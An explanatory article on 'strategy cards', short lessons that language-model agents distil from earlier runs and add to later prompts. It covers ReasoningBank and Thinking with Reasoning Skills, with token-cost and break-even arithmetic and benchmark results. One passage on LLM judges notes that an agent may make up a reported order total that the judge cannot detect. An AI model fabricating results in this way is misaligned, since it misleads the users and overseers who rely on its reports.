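# Strategy cards distilled from past agent runs, and whether they help on a small inference budget

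## What a strategy card is and what it costs to use

A strategy card is a short instruction that a language model writes from the record of an earlier task, for an agent to read on a later one. A typical card describes the situation it applies to, lists the steps that worked there and includes a warning about a mistake from an earlier attempt. Research groups also call them skill cards, tips, memory items or experience cards. The card goes into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers, and the model's parameters don't change. The method therefore works with commercial models that outsiders can query but not retrain.

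An agent without memory can't use what happened in earlier tasks. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a debugging assistant that retries on Monday the fix that crashed the build on Friday. A strategy card of a few lines could prevent that. But the agent has to process those lines on every task where they appear, including tasks where they are useless, and writing the cards also costs money. Both expenses matter on a small budget.

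### The agent loop, tokens and the context window

An agent is a language model running in a loop. Software gives the model a task and an observation, such as a web page or an error message. The model writes an action, and the software carries it out and returns the next observation. The loop ends when the model writes a stop command or the run reaches a step limit. One pass through the loop is a turn, and the full record of turns in one attempt is a trajectory. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) writes a turn as L(q, M, o) → a, where the language model L reads the instruction q, a block of stored text M and the current observation o, and produces the action a. Strategy cards go into M.

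Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Pricing* page puts a token at roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Providers charge a higher rate for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. Output includes the reasoning that many models write before they answer. The context window, the number of tokens a model can handle in one call, has become very large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 128,000 of output.

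A window of that size could hold dozens of old trajectories whole, but there are two reasons to distil them. The first is the amount of text the model has to read. A model keeps nothing between calls, so the agent's software normally resends the transcript at every turn. If each of 20 turns adds 2,000 tokens, the transcript ends at 40,000 tokens, but the model has read 420,000 in total, and it has read anything pasted in at the start 20 times. The second is what Du describes as a dilution effect, in which a model uses any single piece of memory text less reliably as more of it accumulates, and recalls material in the middle of a long context worst.

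### A card beside the attempt it came from

In this invented example, an agent has to report how much money an online shop refunded in March, and it can send requests to the shop's order system. The attempt takes 12 turns and about 33,000 tokens, most of them from refund records, while the strategy card takes about 120 tokens.

| What happened in the attempt | What the card keeps |
|---|---|
| Turns 1 to 4: the agent requests the March refunds, receives 100 records and adds them up. It then opens the shop's monthly summary, which shows 268 refunds. | Trigger: a request returns a round number of records, such as 100, and the task needs a total or a count. |
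| Turns 5 to 9: the agent sends the same request five more times with different date formats. Each time it receives the same 100 records. | Avoid: do not change the date filter to find missing records. The filter is right; the server sends long lists in pages. |
| Turns 10 to 12: the agent finds a "next page" field in the response, fetches the other 168 records, checks the count and reports the sum. | Do: look for a next-page field and request pages until it is empty. Compare the number of records with any count the site displays, then add up. |

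The card leaves out the shop, the month and the amounts because they would help only on the identical task. Wang and colleagues ask for the same thing in their distillation prompt, where "dry cat food" becomes a placeholder for any product name. The avoid-rule is the riskiest line because it relies on a diagnosis that a model inferred from a single run (the filter was fine, the list was incomplete), which could be wrong.

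Layouts vary. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, for instance, use five fields: trigger, do, avoid, check and risk.

### Origins, 2023 to 2024

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent wrote a reflection on each failed attempt and read it before retrying the same task. It usually kept one to three reflections and carried none over to other tasks. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent playing Minecraft stored programs instead of advice. It kept each piece of code that passed a check, filed under a description of what the code did. In *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an agent carried written lessons from task to task. It kept one list of general rules, drawn from successes and failures, and whole successful trajectories as examples.

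In 2024, researchers began to specify when each lesson applies. *AutoGuide* (Fu, Kim and colleagues, 2024) files each guideline under a description of the agent's current situation. One guideline, for example, applies only on the main page of a forum site and identifies the link to the individual forums. *Buffer of Thoughts* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) stores "thought-templates" for reasoning problems, each a general outline for solving one type of problem. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang and colleagues) stores workflows, which pair a goal, such as finding a place by its name on a map site, with generalised steps for reaching it. It takes these workflows only from runs that a model has judged successful.

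AutoGuide's conditional guidelines are the closest precedent for the trigger. The avoid-rule is more like Reflexion's notes on failure and ExpeL's comparisons of failed and successful attempts.

### From attempt to prompt

Most card systems follow roughly the same cycle. An agent attempts a task, a judge marks the result, and a model distils the record of the attempt into a card. The software stores the card, retrieves it for a later task, adds it to the prompt and updates the store.

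A run is easy to judge when the task has a right answer, because a program can compare answers or run tests. Web tasks seldom have one, so Wang and colleagues prompt a language model to label each web run a success or a failure. One wrong label can put a bad workflow into the library. For household tasks in a text-based simulator, Shinn and colleagues also tried a hand-written rule that flagged any run that took more than 30 actions, or that repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles.

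Comparing past runs helps with distillation. Fu and colleagues take a better and a worse trajectory for the same task and find the first step where they diverge. A model describes the situation at that step, and the description becomes the guideline's condition. In ExpeL, Zhao and colleagues compare failed and successful attempts at the same task, and separately look for habits shared by successes on different tasks.

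The software stores each card with a key, which is the text it searches to find the card. A key can be a description of the card, the original task, or the original task plus keywords. In *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, Zhao and colleagues have a model add 10 to 20 keywords to each card.

Two search methods are the most widely used. The first, BM25, ranks stored texts by the words they share with the query. Rare shared words count for more than frequent ones, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. BM25 also discounts long texts so that they don't rank higher just for being long. It needs no model call, but it fails when the query and the stored text describe the same problem in different words.

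An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software embeds every key once, embeds each new task on arrival and picks the nearest keys. A request to sum the May invoices shares few words with a card about March refunds, but their embeddings may well be close. The request's embedding may also be close to that of a card about refund policy, which wouldn't help with the task. Hybrid retrieval merges the embedding ranking with the BM25 ranking. In their 2026 experiments, Zhao and colleagues chose BM25 for mathematics, where related problems share formulas and theorem names, and hybrid retrieval for programming, where problems with very different stories can require the same algorithm.

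Either method can rank a whole library even when nothing in it fits. Yang and colleagues' system therefore treats a task as new if its best similarity score falls below a threshold set between 0.5 and 0.7, and falls back on one of three generic templates. Du adds that the agent's latest input often makes a poor query, and that the record most similar to a task may not be the most useful.

The amount of guidance put in the prompt has large effects. ExpeL includes its entire rule list. *Agent Workflow Memory* groups tasks by website and supplies all the workflows for that site. AutoGuide selects a few guidelines at every turn. In tests by Fu and colleagues on forum tasks from the web benchmark WebArena, an agent succeeded 8.0% of the time without guidance, 21.8% with ExpeL's full list, and 47.1% with AutoGuide's selected guidelines. On a shopping benchmark, the full list raised the success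 rate from 30% to 35% but lowered the average reward from 66.4 to 60.9. ExpeL and AutoGuide also write their rules differently, so selection may account for only part of the gap between them.

How a library is updated determines what it contains after a thousand tasks. A new ExpeL rule starts with a score of two. The score rises if the rule is endorsed or edited in a later distillation round and falls if it is rejected, and the rule is deleted when its score reaches zero. Yang and colleagues add a new template only if no stored one is too similar. That keeps the store small, but it also keeps the first template of each kind, even when a later one is better. Du warns that stored text shapes an agent's later decisions, which are then stored themselves, so one bad entry can contaminate many steps.

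### Tokens, turns, calls and the library

Du defines the efficiency of a memory as the tokens, delay and storage it uses per unit of benefit. For cards, it helps to break down this resource use further, because a card can reduce one part while increasing another.

A strategy card always increases input tokens by its own length. Output tokens fall if the card replaces reasoning the model would otherwise have written, and rise if it leads the model to reason more. In an example on Anthropic's price page, an hour of coding with Claude Opus 5 uses 50,000 input tokens, which cost 25 cents, and 15,000 output tokens, which cost 37.5 cents. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from a cache of text the model has already processed, the input cost drops to 7 cents.

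Turns are a separate budget, and most test set-ups stop an agent after a fixed number of them. In early results, agents with stored experience used fewer turns. On WebArena, Wang and colleagues report that an agent with workflows averaged 5.9 steps per task and had a 35.5% success rate, while a comparable agent without them averaged 7.9 steps and had a 15.0% success rate. The *Voyager* experiments gave the Minecraft agent four unfamiliar goals in a new world. It needed 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average with its code library and 26 to 36 without it, though each figure rests on at most three runs.

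A method can require more model calls even if its prompts get no longer. *Buffer of Thoughts* uses one call to extract the key facts of a problem, another to solve it and a third to distil a new template. Yang and colleagues report that this totals 12% of the cost of methods that explore many lines of reasoning in parallel, but a single plain prompt would need only one call. AutoGuide needs a call at every turn to describe the situation, and sometimes another to choose among guidelines, before the call that picks the action. *HippoSpark* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) assesses the state of the reasoning before each step and verifies the step afterwards. For a user whose plan limits calls, or who cares about delay, the extra calls will matter more than the few hundred tokens a card adds to the prompt.

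The card library must also be built once, before any task can benefit from it. To build one for mathematics, Zhao and colleagues ran a model on 93,000 source problems and had a stronger model summarise the results. Published savings usually refer to the cost per request after such work is done.

### When a card breaks even

Take a single answer first. A card of n input tokens shortens the output by s tokens. It lowers the bill when

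n × input price < s × output price.

A card of n tokens saves money only if it shortens the output by more than n / r tokens, where r is the output price divided by the input price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so r is 5. A 200-token card must therefore save more than 40 output tokens, or about 30 words. At exactly 40, the card's cost and the saving are both 0.16 cents.

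The ratio varies by model and prompt length. On a price list from September 2026, OpenAI charged eight times as much for output as for input on gpt-5.3-codex, which lowers the threshold to 25 tokens. GPT-6 Astra's output cost five times as much as its input on ordinary prompts but 3.75 times as much on very long ones, where the same card must save more than 53 tokens.

These thresholds are low, and a card that fits the task should usually meet them. A card that does not fit adds to the cost without saving any tokens. If a 200-token card helps on one task in ten and does nothing on the other nine, it has to save more than 400 output tokens when it does help. With five such cards in every prompt, the average saving has to exceed 200 output tokens per task. When Zhao and colleagues gave the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B five cards per programming problem, its average output rose from 5,080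 tokens to 5,177, and the cost per problem rose by 4.8%.

In a run of T turns the model rereads the card each time. At full price the condition would be s > nT / r, or 800 output tokens for a 200-token card over 20 turns. Caching changes that. The provider charges w times the input price to store the text on the first turn and c times the input price to read it back on each later turn, so a card breaks even when

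s > (n / r) × [w + c × (T − 1)].

On Anthropic's price page, w is 1.25 for text that stays in the cache for five minutes, and c is usually 0.1 but is 0.025 for Claude Fable 5.1. The table uses r = 5 and shows how many output tokens a 200-token card must save over a whole run.

| Turns in the run | No caching | Cache reads at 0.1 | Cache reads at 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 66 | 54 |
| 20 | 800 | 126 | 69 |
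| 50 | 2,000 | 246 | 99 |

The figures apply when the cache never expires between turns and the same card stays in the same place in the prompt. Providers match a prompt against the cache from its beginning, so a system that swaps cards near the top at every turn loses the discount on everything below them.

In long runs, though, saving output tokens matters less than skipping turns, because each skipped turn avoids rereading the whole transcript. With 30,000 tokens in context and cache reads priced at 0.1 times fresh input, that rereading costs as much as 3,000 fresh input tokens. The 200-token card costs the equivalent of 630 over all 20 turns, so avoiding one turn saves almost five times the cost of the card. By the same arithmetic, one needless check prompted by a card costs several times what the card saves. The refund card is an extreme case, since it would prevent five requests that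 each return about 4,000 tokens of records the agent already has.

Writing the card adds a further cost. If the agent had to do the original task anyway, the extra expense is the distillation call. At Fable 5.2 prices, reading the 33,000-token refund attempt and writing 120 tokens costs about 27 cents. Suppose each later use saves 500 output tokens, worth 2 cents, and adds a tenth of a cent of input. The card then recovers its cost on the fifteenth use. Many cards in a large library will be used fewer than fifteen times, so the library breaks even only if savings from the other cards make up the loss.

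The comparison so far assumes that the answer is equally good with and without the card. When accuracy changes, the better measure is cost per solved task, which is the average cost per attempt divided by the success rate. In the GPT-OSS-120B case, each attempt cost 4.8% more, but the share of programming problems solved rose from 54.2% to 58.3%, a relative gain of 7.6%, so each solved problem cost about 2.6% less. A hard limit also changes the calculation. Under a cap of ten turns, the refund agent fails without its card because it needs twelve, but with the card it could finish in seven.

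## ReasoningBank: lessons from an agent's own successes and failures

Agent Workflow Memory stores routines only from runs that a model has judged successful, so an agent that fails most of its tasks adds little to the library. ReasoningBank, a system built mainly by researchers at Google, also writes cards from failed runs. In *ReasoningBank* (2025), Ouyang, Yan and colleagues tested it on agents that start with an empty memory and take tasks one at a time. The agent never sees the correct answers and has only a language model's judgment of whether each run succeeded.

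### From a finished run to the next prompt

Each finished task triggers two extra model calls. In the first, the model that ran the agent judges the run. It reads the user's request, the agent's thoughts and actions, the final state of the web page and the agent's reply, and answers "success" or "failure". If the user wanted information, the run succeeds only if the reply contains it and the actions were enough to find it. For instance, an agent asked for a shop's top search terms should have sorted the list by number of searches. If the user wanted to change something on the site, the judge looks at the actions and the final page and ignores the reply.

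The verdict determines the prompt for the second call. After a success, the model explains why the run worked and which strategies would carry over to other tasks. After a failure, it works out what went wrong and how to prevent it. In both cases, the model can write at most three memory items per run, and the lessons should not depend on a particular website or request.

ReasoningBank's version of a strategy card is called a memory item. Its title names the strategy, its description summarises the strategy in a sentence, and its content gives the reasoning steps or advice. There is no separate field for an avoid-rule, so warnings go into the content. In *ReasoningBank*, a summary on Google's research blog, Yan and Lee (2026) give the example of checking which page you are on before loading more results, to avoid getting stuck in endless scrolling.

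The items have no trigger field either. The software stores each run's items with an embedding of the original request. When a new request arrives, it finds the most similar past request and copies the titles and contents of that run's items, but not their descriptions, into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the model's input. The prompt also tells the agent to discuss at every step whether to use each item, which adds output tokens to every turn. According to a third-party review, also titled *ReasoningBank*, of the released code, the software sets no minimum similarity, so even a poor match goes into the prompt.

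ReasoningBank adds new items without merging duplicates or removing advice that turned out badly. When Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) re-ran the released code for *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, the bank held about 520 items after 187 shopping tasks. Ouyang and colleagues kept this part simple to measure the effect of the items' content. They also saw the advice become more sophisticated during a run. Early items about finding a user's information recommend looking for navigation links, while later ones recommend using search filters and checking the result against the task. But the early items stay in the bank, and a request that resembles an early task can still retrieve them.

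### Accuracy on web and programming tasks

The main test used 684 WebArena tasks on a shopping site, its administration pages, a code-hosting site and a forum, with a limit of 30 steps per task. The baselines included Synapse, an earlier method that puts whole past trajectories in the prompt, and Agent Workflow Memory. ReasoningBank and these two systems used the same retrieval and storage code and differed only in what they extracted from a run, so the comparison is a fair test of the cards themselves.

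| Memory | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-pro | Claude-3.7-sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5%, 9.7 steps | 46.7%, 8.8 steps | 41.7%, 8.0 steps |
| Synapse | 42.1%, 9.2 steps | 47.7%, 8.5 steps | 42.6%, 7.9 steps |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 44.1%, 9.0 steps | 47.6%, 8.7 steps | 40.8%, 8.9 steps |
| ReasoningBank | 48.8%, 8.3 steps | 53.9%, 7.4 steps | 46.3%, 7.3 steps |

With Gemini-2.5-flash, ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 8.3 points over no memory, or about 57 more solved tasks. With Claude, it raised the rate by 4.6 points, or about 31 tasks. Workflows made Claude slightly worse than having no memory and added almost a step per task.

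In one case where memory helped, the agent was asked for the date of a customer's first purchase. Without memory, it looked only at the "Recent Orders" table and gave the date of the most recent purchase. With a retrieved hint, it opened the full order history and found the correct date.

Ouyang and colleagues also argue that the items transfer between websites, citing an average lead of 4.6 points over the strongest rival on tasks that involve several sites. There are only 29 such tasks, so the lead amounts to four more tasks solved across three models. ReasoningBank solved four tasks with each of the two Gemini models and one with Claude, while the best rival solved three and two with the Gemini models and none with Claude.

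Mind2Web, a benchmark that scores each step of a web task separately, has a larger test of transfer, with 912 tasks from unfamiliar domains. ReasoningBank raised the share of correct steps from 31.9% to 36.6% with Gemini-2.5-flash and from 35.0% to 38.1% with Gemini-2.5-pro. These improvements were almost never enough to complete a task, which requires every step to be right. The share of tasks completed rose from 1.0% to 1.6% with Flash and from 1.4% to 1.7% with Pro.

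The programming test was SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 reported bugs in real software projects, where a fix must pass the project's tests. With ReasoningBank, the share of bugs Gemini-2.5-flash fixed rose from 34.2% to 38.8%, and its average run fell from 30.3 steps to 27.5. Gemini-2.5-pro's share rose from 54.0% to 57.4%, and its average run fell from 21.1 steps to 19.8. Raw trajectories raised Gemini-2.5-flash's score by about one percentage point and slightly lowered Gemini-2.5-pro's.

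Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weight model, also did better with ReasoningBank, solving 24.1% of the shopping tasks compared with 17.1% without it. It had to judge its own runs and write its own items.

Results from other groups are less favourable. In the re-run by Hajimiri and colleagues, ReasoningBank did not beat a plain agent that was allowed more steps. Liu and colleagues found it worse overall than plain prompting on mathematics, science and programming problems. *Memory Tax* (2026) tested ReasoningBank alongside other memory methods and found that several of them did worse on tool use than simply retrieving old trajectories.

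### Fewer steps, slightly more tokens

Ouyang and colleagues claim that ReasoningBank reduces the number of steps by up to 16%. That figure counts only the agent's own turns, not the judging and extraction calls. A separate count of tokens per task includes those calls.

| Memory | Agent's turns | Judging | Extraction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,847 | 0 | 0 | 50,847 |
| Synapse | 55,921 | 2,594 | 0 | 58,515 |
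| Agent Workflow Memory | 53,820 | 2,479 | 3,074 | 59,373 |
| ReasoningBank | 49,306 | 2,186 | 1,562 | 53,054 |

ReasoningBank used 4.3% more tokens than running the agent without memory. The agent took 14% fewer steps with Gemini-2.5-flash, but its own token use fell by only 3%, probably because it had to read the memory items and discuss them at each step. Judging and extraction then used more tokens than the agent had saved.

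The result looks better per solved task, where ReasoningBank cuts token use by 13%, from about 125,500 without memory to 108,700. The published totals don't separate input tokens from output tokens, so they can't be converted into money.

If each step takes one model call, the agent makes 9.7 calls per task without memory and 8.3 with ReasoningBank. ReasoningBank also needs one call to judge the run and one to extract lessons from it, which brings its total to 10.3. It would therefore have an advantage under a cap on the agent's turns, but not under a cap on all model calls.

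The overhead may also be much larger in other set-ups. With the newer Gemini 3 Flash, Hajimiri and colleagues measured 17,000 to 27,000 tokens per task for ReasoningBank's supporting calls, depending on the website, compared with about 3,700 in the original experiments.

Shorter successful runs account for much of the saving in steps. On shopping tasks, the average successful run fell from 6.8 steps to 4.7 with memory, and the average failed run from 8.7 to 7.3. On the code-hosting site, failed runs averaged 15.7 steps without memory and 15.5 with it, so an agent that fails there still uses almost as much of its budget. These averages compare different sets of tasks, since the agent with memory solved some that the agent without memory failed.

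### Failed runs and the number of items

Ouyang and colleagues ran their ablations, which change one part of the system at a time, on the 187 shopping tasks with Gemini-2.5-flash. The agent solved 39.0% of the tasks without memory, 46.5% with memory items from successful runs only, and 49.7% with items from failed runs as well. Most of the gain came from successes. Adding failed runs raised Synapse from 40.6% to 41.7% but lowered Agent Workflow Memory from 44.4% to 42.2%. A workflow from a failed run presents the wrong steps as a routine to follow, whereas ReasoningBank prompts the model to identify the mistake and a way to prevent it.

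The second ablation varied how many past runs supplied items. The success rate was 49.7% with one run, 46.0% with two, 45.5% with three and 44.4% with four. Each run can contribute up to three items, so the agent may have read as many as twelve with four runs. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the extra items introduce conflicts or noise. This result suits a small inference budget, because the shortest prompt also had the highest success rate.

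The difference between 46.5% and 49.7%, however, is six tasks. Hajimiri and colleagues ran ReasoningBank three times on the same shopping tasks with each of three models, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.6, 2.7 and 7.5 points, depending on the model. Chance alone could therefore produce the 3.2-point gap attributed to failed runs. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 10.7-point gap between no memory and the full system, or for the steady fall of more than five points as the number of retrieved runs rose from one to four.

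### How often the judge is wrong

The judge's verdict determines whether a run becomes advice to follow or a warning. Ouyang and colleagues found that the verdict matched the true outcome 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. To test the effect of wrong verdicts, they labeled runs with their true outcomes instead, then flipped a chosen share of the labels at random. Success rates were similar when 70% to 90% of the labels were correct, and highest when all of them were. They conclude that ReasoningBank is robust to errors by the judge.

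Randomly flipped labels probably do less harm than a judge's real errors. A judge that accepts a plausible wrong answer to one kind of request is likely to accept it again, so the bank could fill with bad advice about such requests. Random errors are spread over all tasks and leave most groups of similar requests with a majority of correct labels.

The judge may also be less accurate than the simulation assumed. Hajimiri and colleagues compared its verdicts with the benchmark's scoring and found that 52.9% of the shopping runs it labelled successes were failures with Gemini 3 Flash, and 59.5% with GPT-5.4-mini. Of the Gemini shopping runs labelled failures, 40.7% had succeeded, and for those runs the extraction prompt contained an instruction to explain a failure that had not happened.

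These counts imply that the judge was right on about 53% of shopping tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, 59% of administration tasks and 73% of forum tasks. The first two figures are below the range in which Ouyang and colleagues found stable results, and the first is little better than a coin toss. The two groups used different models and scoring code, which may explain part of the gap between 53% and 72.7%.

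A stronger judge might not solve the problem, because the judge sees only what the agent wrote and the last page it reached. If the agent reports an order total, the judge often can't tell whether the number came from an earlier page or the agent made it up. Hajimiri and colleagues estimate that showing the judge every page of a ten-step run on a content-heavy site would take hundreds of thousands of tokens, more than the run itself.

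A correct verdict can still lead to a bad lesson. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) points out that an agent may misread the cause of a failure and store advice that leads to the same failure again.

Bad items matter because agents consider them. Hajimiri and colleagues counted an average of 8 to 12 mentions of memory items per task. A reasonable item can also distract the agent. One agent, asked for the five best-selling products of 2023, retrieved advice about handling ties in rankings, concentrated on breaking ties and got the fourth and fifth products wrong. An agent without memory read the same report and listed all five correctly.

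### Several attempts per task

Test-time scaling means using more computation on each task, for example by attempting it several times and choosing the best result. Ouyang and colleagues combine it with ReasoningBank in memory-aware test-time scaling (MaTTS), which also uses the extra attempts to write better memory items.

In the parallel version, the agent attempts the same task k times with the same retrieved items. The model then compares all k attempts in one prompt, looking for what the successful ones had in common and which mistakes the failed ones made, and writes up to five items. A strategy that appears in several successful attempts is less likely to have worked by chance than one taken from a single run. In the sequential version, the agent makes one attempt and repeatedly rechecks it, and its notes from those checks serve as material for new items.

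With k = 5 on the shopping tasks, a model picked the best of the five parallel attempts, and the success rate rose from 49.7% to 55.1%. The sequential version reached 54.5%. When the system wrote items from each parallel attempt without comparing the attempts, the success rate was 52.4%, so the comparison added 2.7 points, or five tasks.

Part of the improvement comes from having five results to choose from. To separate that from the effect of better items, Ouyang and colleagues also scored one randomly chosen attempt per task, and 53.0% of these attempts succeeded. Better items may therefore account for 3.3 of the 5.4 points. On the full WebArena set, the same measure rose from 48.8% to 51.8% with Gemini-2.5-flash, from 53.9% to 56.3% with Gemini-2.5-pro, and from 46.3% to 48.8% with Claude.

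The reported number of steps per attempt also fell, from 8.3 to 7.9 with Gemini-2.5-flash. But five attempts take about 40 steps, plus the call that compares them, for a gain of three points. MaTTS therefore shows no benefit on a small inference budget. It might still be a way to build a bank in advance for an agent that later gets one attempt per task, but the experiments don't test this, because the agent made five attempts at every task in the stream.

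The single-attempt results are more relevant to a small budget. On the shopping tasks, one attempt with ReasoningBank succeeded 49.7% of the time. Five attempts without memory, with a model choosing the best, succeeded 42.2% of the time and used several times as much inference. At least one of the five was correct on 52.4% of tasks, so the lower score was partly due to choosing the wrong attempt. With a reliable way to recognise the correct one, five attempts would have solved slightly more tasks than one attempt with memory, but would still have used much more inference.

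## Thinking with Reasoning Skills: trigger, do and avoid cards for mathematics and programming

ReasoningBank relies on a model's guess about whether each run succeeded. In mathematics and programming, software can check the answer instead. Zhao and colleagues use such checks in Thinking with Reasoning Skills (TRS), which writes cards from earlier problems and adds them to the prompt for a new one. The model reads the cards and the problem once and writes a single answer, with no agent loop, so the inference budget here is the token count and price of that one call.

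The paper's subtitle is "Fewer Tokens, More Accuracy". Output got shorter in most of the tests, and accuracy rose in some. On mathematics, much of the reduction in length may come from instructions to be brief that accompany the cards.

### How TRS writes and retrieves a card

A model first attempts each source problem, and software marks the answer. Gemini Flash, a stronger model, then reads the problem, the correct answer, the whole attempt and the mark, and writes a card with five short fields. *Trigger* lists the signs that the card applies. *Do* gives the shortest usable recipe, and *Avoid* lists approaches that fail. *Check* lists what to verify before answering, and *Risk* covers edge cases where the recipe fails.

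If an attempt was marked correct, Gemini records the essential pattern, such as a transformation or an outline of an algorithm. If it was marked wrong, Gemini describes the mistake and a correction that would also apply to other problems. Gemini has the right answer in both cases, whereas ReasoningBank never does. But a wrong final answer doesn't show which step went wrong, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to find out.

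Each card must also meet three rules. It can't copy the problem's constants, answer or full code. Its advice must be steps or checks that a solver can carry out, and each field can have only a few bullet points. Zhao and colleagues discard cards that copy details, lack a field or break the layout. These rules screen the card's form but don't test whether its advice is correct or helps on a second problem.

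Each card's retrieval key is the text of its source problem followed by the card's keywords. TRS supplies one card for a mathematics problem and five for a programming problem. In the mathematics prompts, the cards appear as optional "solving hints" that the model has to ignore completely if they aren't relevant, so the model itself is the main safeguard against a bad match.

### One problem, from a long attempt to a short one

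Zhao and colleagues illustrate the process with a calculus problem. The formulas below are invented, but the steps follow theirs.

The source problem is to find ∫ 2x cos(x²) dx. The model first tries integration by parts, which produces a harder integral. It then tries trigonometric identities, which don't simplify cos(x²). Finally, it sets u = x², because 2x is the derivative of x². The problem becomes ∫ cos u du, and the answer is sin(x²) + C. Since the answer is correct, the card keeps the substitution as its recipe and lists the two failed attempts as a warning.

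| Field | Card |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The integrand is a function of g(x) multiplied by g′(x), or by a constant multiple of g′(x). |
| Do | Set u = g(x), replace g′(x) dx with du, adjust the constant and integrate. |
| Avoid | Do not start with integration by parts or trigonometric identities. |
| Check | Differentiate the result and compare it with the integrand. |
| Risk | The integral may need another method if the remaining factor is not a constant multiple of g′(x), as in ∫ cos(x²) dx. |

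The keywords are "integral", "composite function", "chain rule" and "substitution". Later the model has to find ∫ x² exp(x³) dx. With the card in its prompt, it sets u = x³, so du = 3x² dx. The integral becomes one third of ∫ exp(u) du, and the answer is exp(x³)/3 + C. The card doesn't mention cosines, so it also works for an exponential.

Finding the card is less certain than using it. BM25 matches on shared words, and a problem that consists of "calculate" and a formula contains none of the four keywords. The match would then depend on symbols such as the integral sign, which many other keys also contain. A problem with more words gives BM25 more to match.

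### The two libraries

The mathematics problems come from *DeepMath-103K* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a set of problems with checkable answers assembled for training reasoning models. Zhao and colleagues used 93,000 of them to build the library and kept 10,000 others for testing.

For programming, they started from 34,000 competition problems, removed those that their judging software couldn't mark reliably, and set aside 1,000 for testing. That left 26,641 source problems, which they gave to both Gemini 3 Flash and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. Both models solved 16,851 of the problems, Gemini alone solved 2,521, Doubao alone solved 570, and neither solved 6,699.

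The published programming library has 42,564 cards. Of these, 31,044 are success cards and 5,069 are contrast cards, which compare a correct attempt with a wrong one. The other 6,451 are failure cards, of which 3,733 cover wrong approaches and 2,718 cover missed edge cases. To limit repetition, the system uses success cards from only one of the two models, along with all the contrast and failure cards. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the library without its contrast and failure cards, so their results don't show whether those 11,520 cards help.

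### Accuracy, output tokens and cost

The main experiment compares TRS with direct prompting, in which the model gets the problem without cards. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test case on the first try. The cost figures include the longer prompt but not the work of building the library.

| Model and task | Accuracy, direct → cards | Output tokens, direct → cards | Change in cost |
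|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, mathematics | 94.8% → 95.5% | 7,490 → 6,106 | −17.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 Pro, mathematics | 95.1% → 94.9% | 3,453 → 1,411 | −53.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, mathematics | 93.7% → 93.7% | 1,257 → 976 | −16.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, mathematics | 59.6% → 61.4% | 819 → 650 | −6.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, programming | 72.0% → 71.7% | 20,206 → 17,072 | −14.8% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, programming | 63.6% → 64.4% | 7,500 → 6,730 | −6.0% |
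| GPT-OSS-120B, programming | 54.2% → 58.3% | 5,080 → 5,177 | +4.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, programming | 22.0% → 24.4% | 726 → 480 | −6.3% |

Output length and cost fell in seven of the eight rows. Both claims in the subtitle hold in only four rows: Gemini on mathematics, Doubao on programming, and GPT-4o-mini on both. The largest gain in accuracy, 4.1 points for GPT-OSS-120B on programming, came with longer output and a higher cost, though the extra problems solved more than made up for the increase.

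On programming, GPT-4o-mini's output fell by a third but its cost fell by only 6.3%, because its answers were short even without the cards and the five cards in the prompt accounted for a relatively large share of its cost. A model that writes thousands of tokens per problem has much more output to cut.

Some of the accuracy differences are small enough to be chance. Zhao and colleagues also sorted the 1,000 programming test problems by which model had solved them. Those counts imply that Gemini solved 72.8% without cards and Doubao 65.4%, but the table reports 72.0% and 63.6%. If the counts come from a separate run, Doubao's score moved by 1.8 points with no change in the method, more than twice the gain attributed to its cards. GPT-OSS-120B's gain of 4.1 points is harder to attribute to chance, but it amounts to 41 problems.

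Building the library for mathematics also took many tokens. If Doubao used as many output tokens on each source problem as it did on the test problems, the 93,000 attempts took about 320 million. Cards save Doubao about 2,040 output tokens per problem, so it would have to answer roughly 157,000 more problems to save that many. GPT-OSS-120B saves 281 tokens per problem and would have to answer about 416,000 to make up for the tokens used in its own attempts. Neither figure includes the calls that wrote the cards. Zhao and colleagues have published their cards, so other users can skip this step if their problems are similar.

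### Savings from cards and savings from brevity prompts

On mathematics, the prompts with cards also differ from direct prompting by asking for a short answer, for two model families. The default prompt for Doubao, called Short, tells the model to think step by step within a stated number of tokens. The default for GPT-OSS-120B, called Draft, tells it to write only a minimal draft of each step, with five words at most.

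Both instructions come from methods that use no cards. In TALE-EP, the model estimates how many tokens a problem needs and then solves it within that budget. Chain of Draft limits each reasoning step to five words. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of reasoning methods, per-question budgets have cut reasoning tokens by about two thirds on mathematics with small losses of accuracy, and Chain of Draft has used as little as 7.6% of the usual tokens. A brevity instruction alone can therefore produce a reduction as large as Doubao's 59% with cards.

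Zhao and colleagues make the same point in their paper's opening chart. Chain of Draft and TRS each cut the total cost by about 40% compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but only Chain of Draft lowered accuracy.

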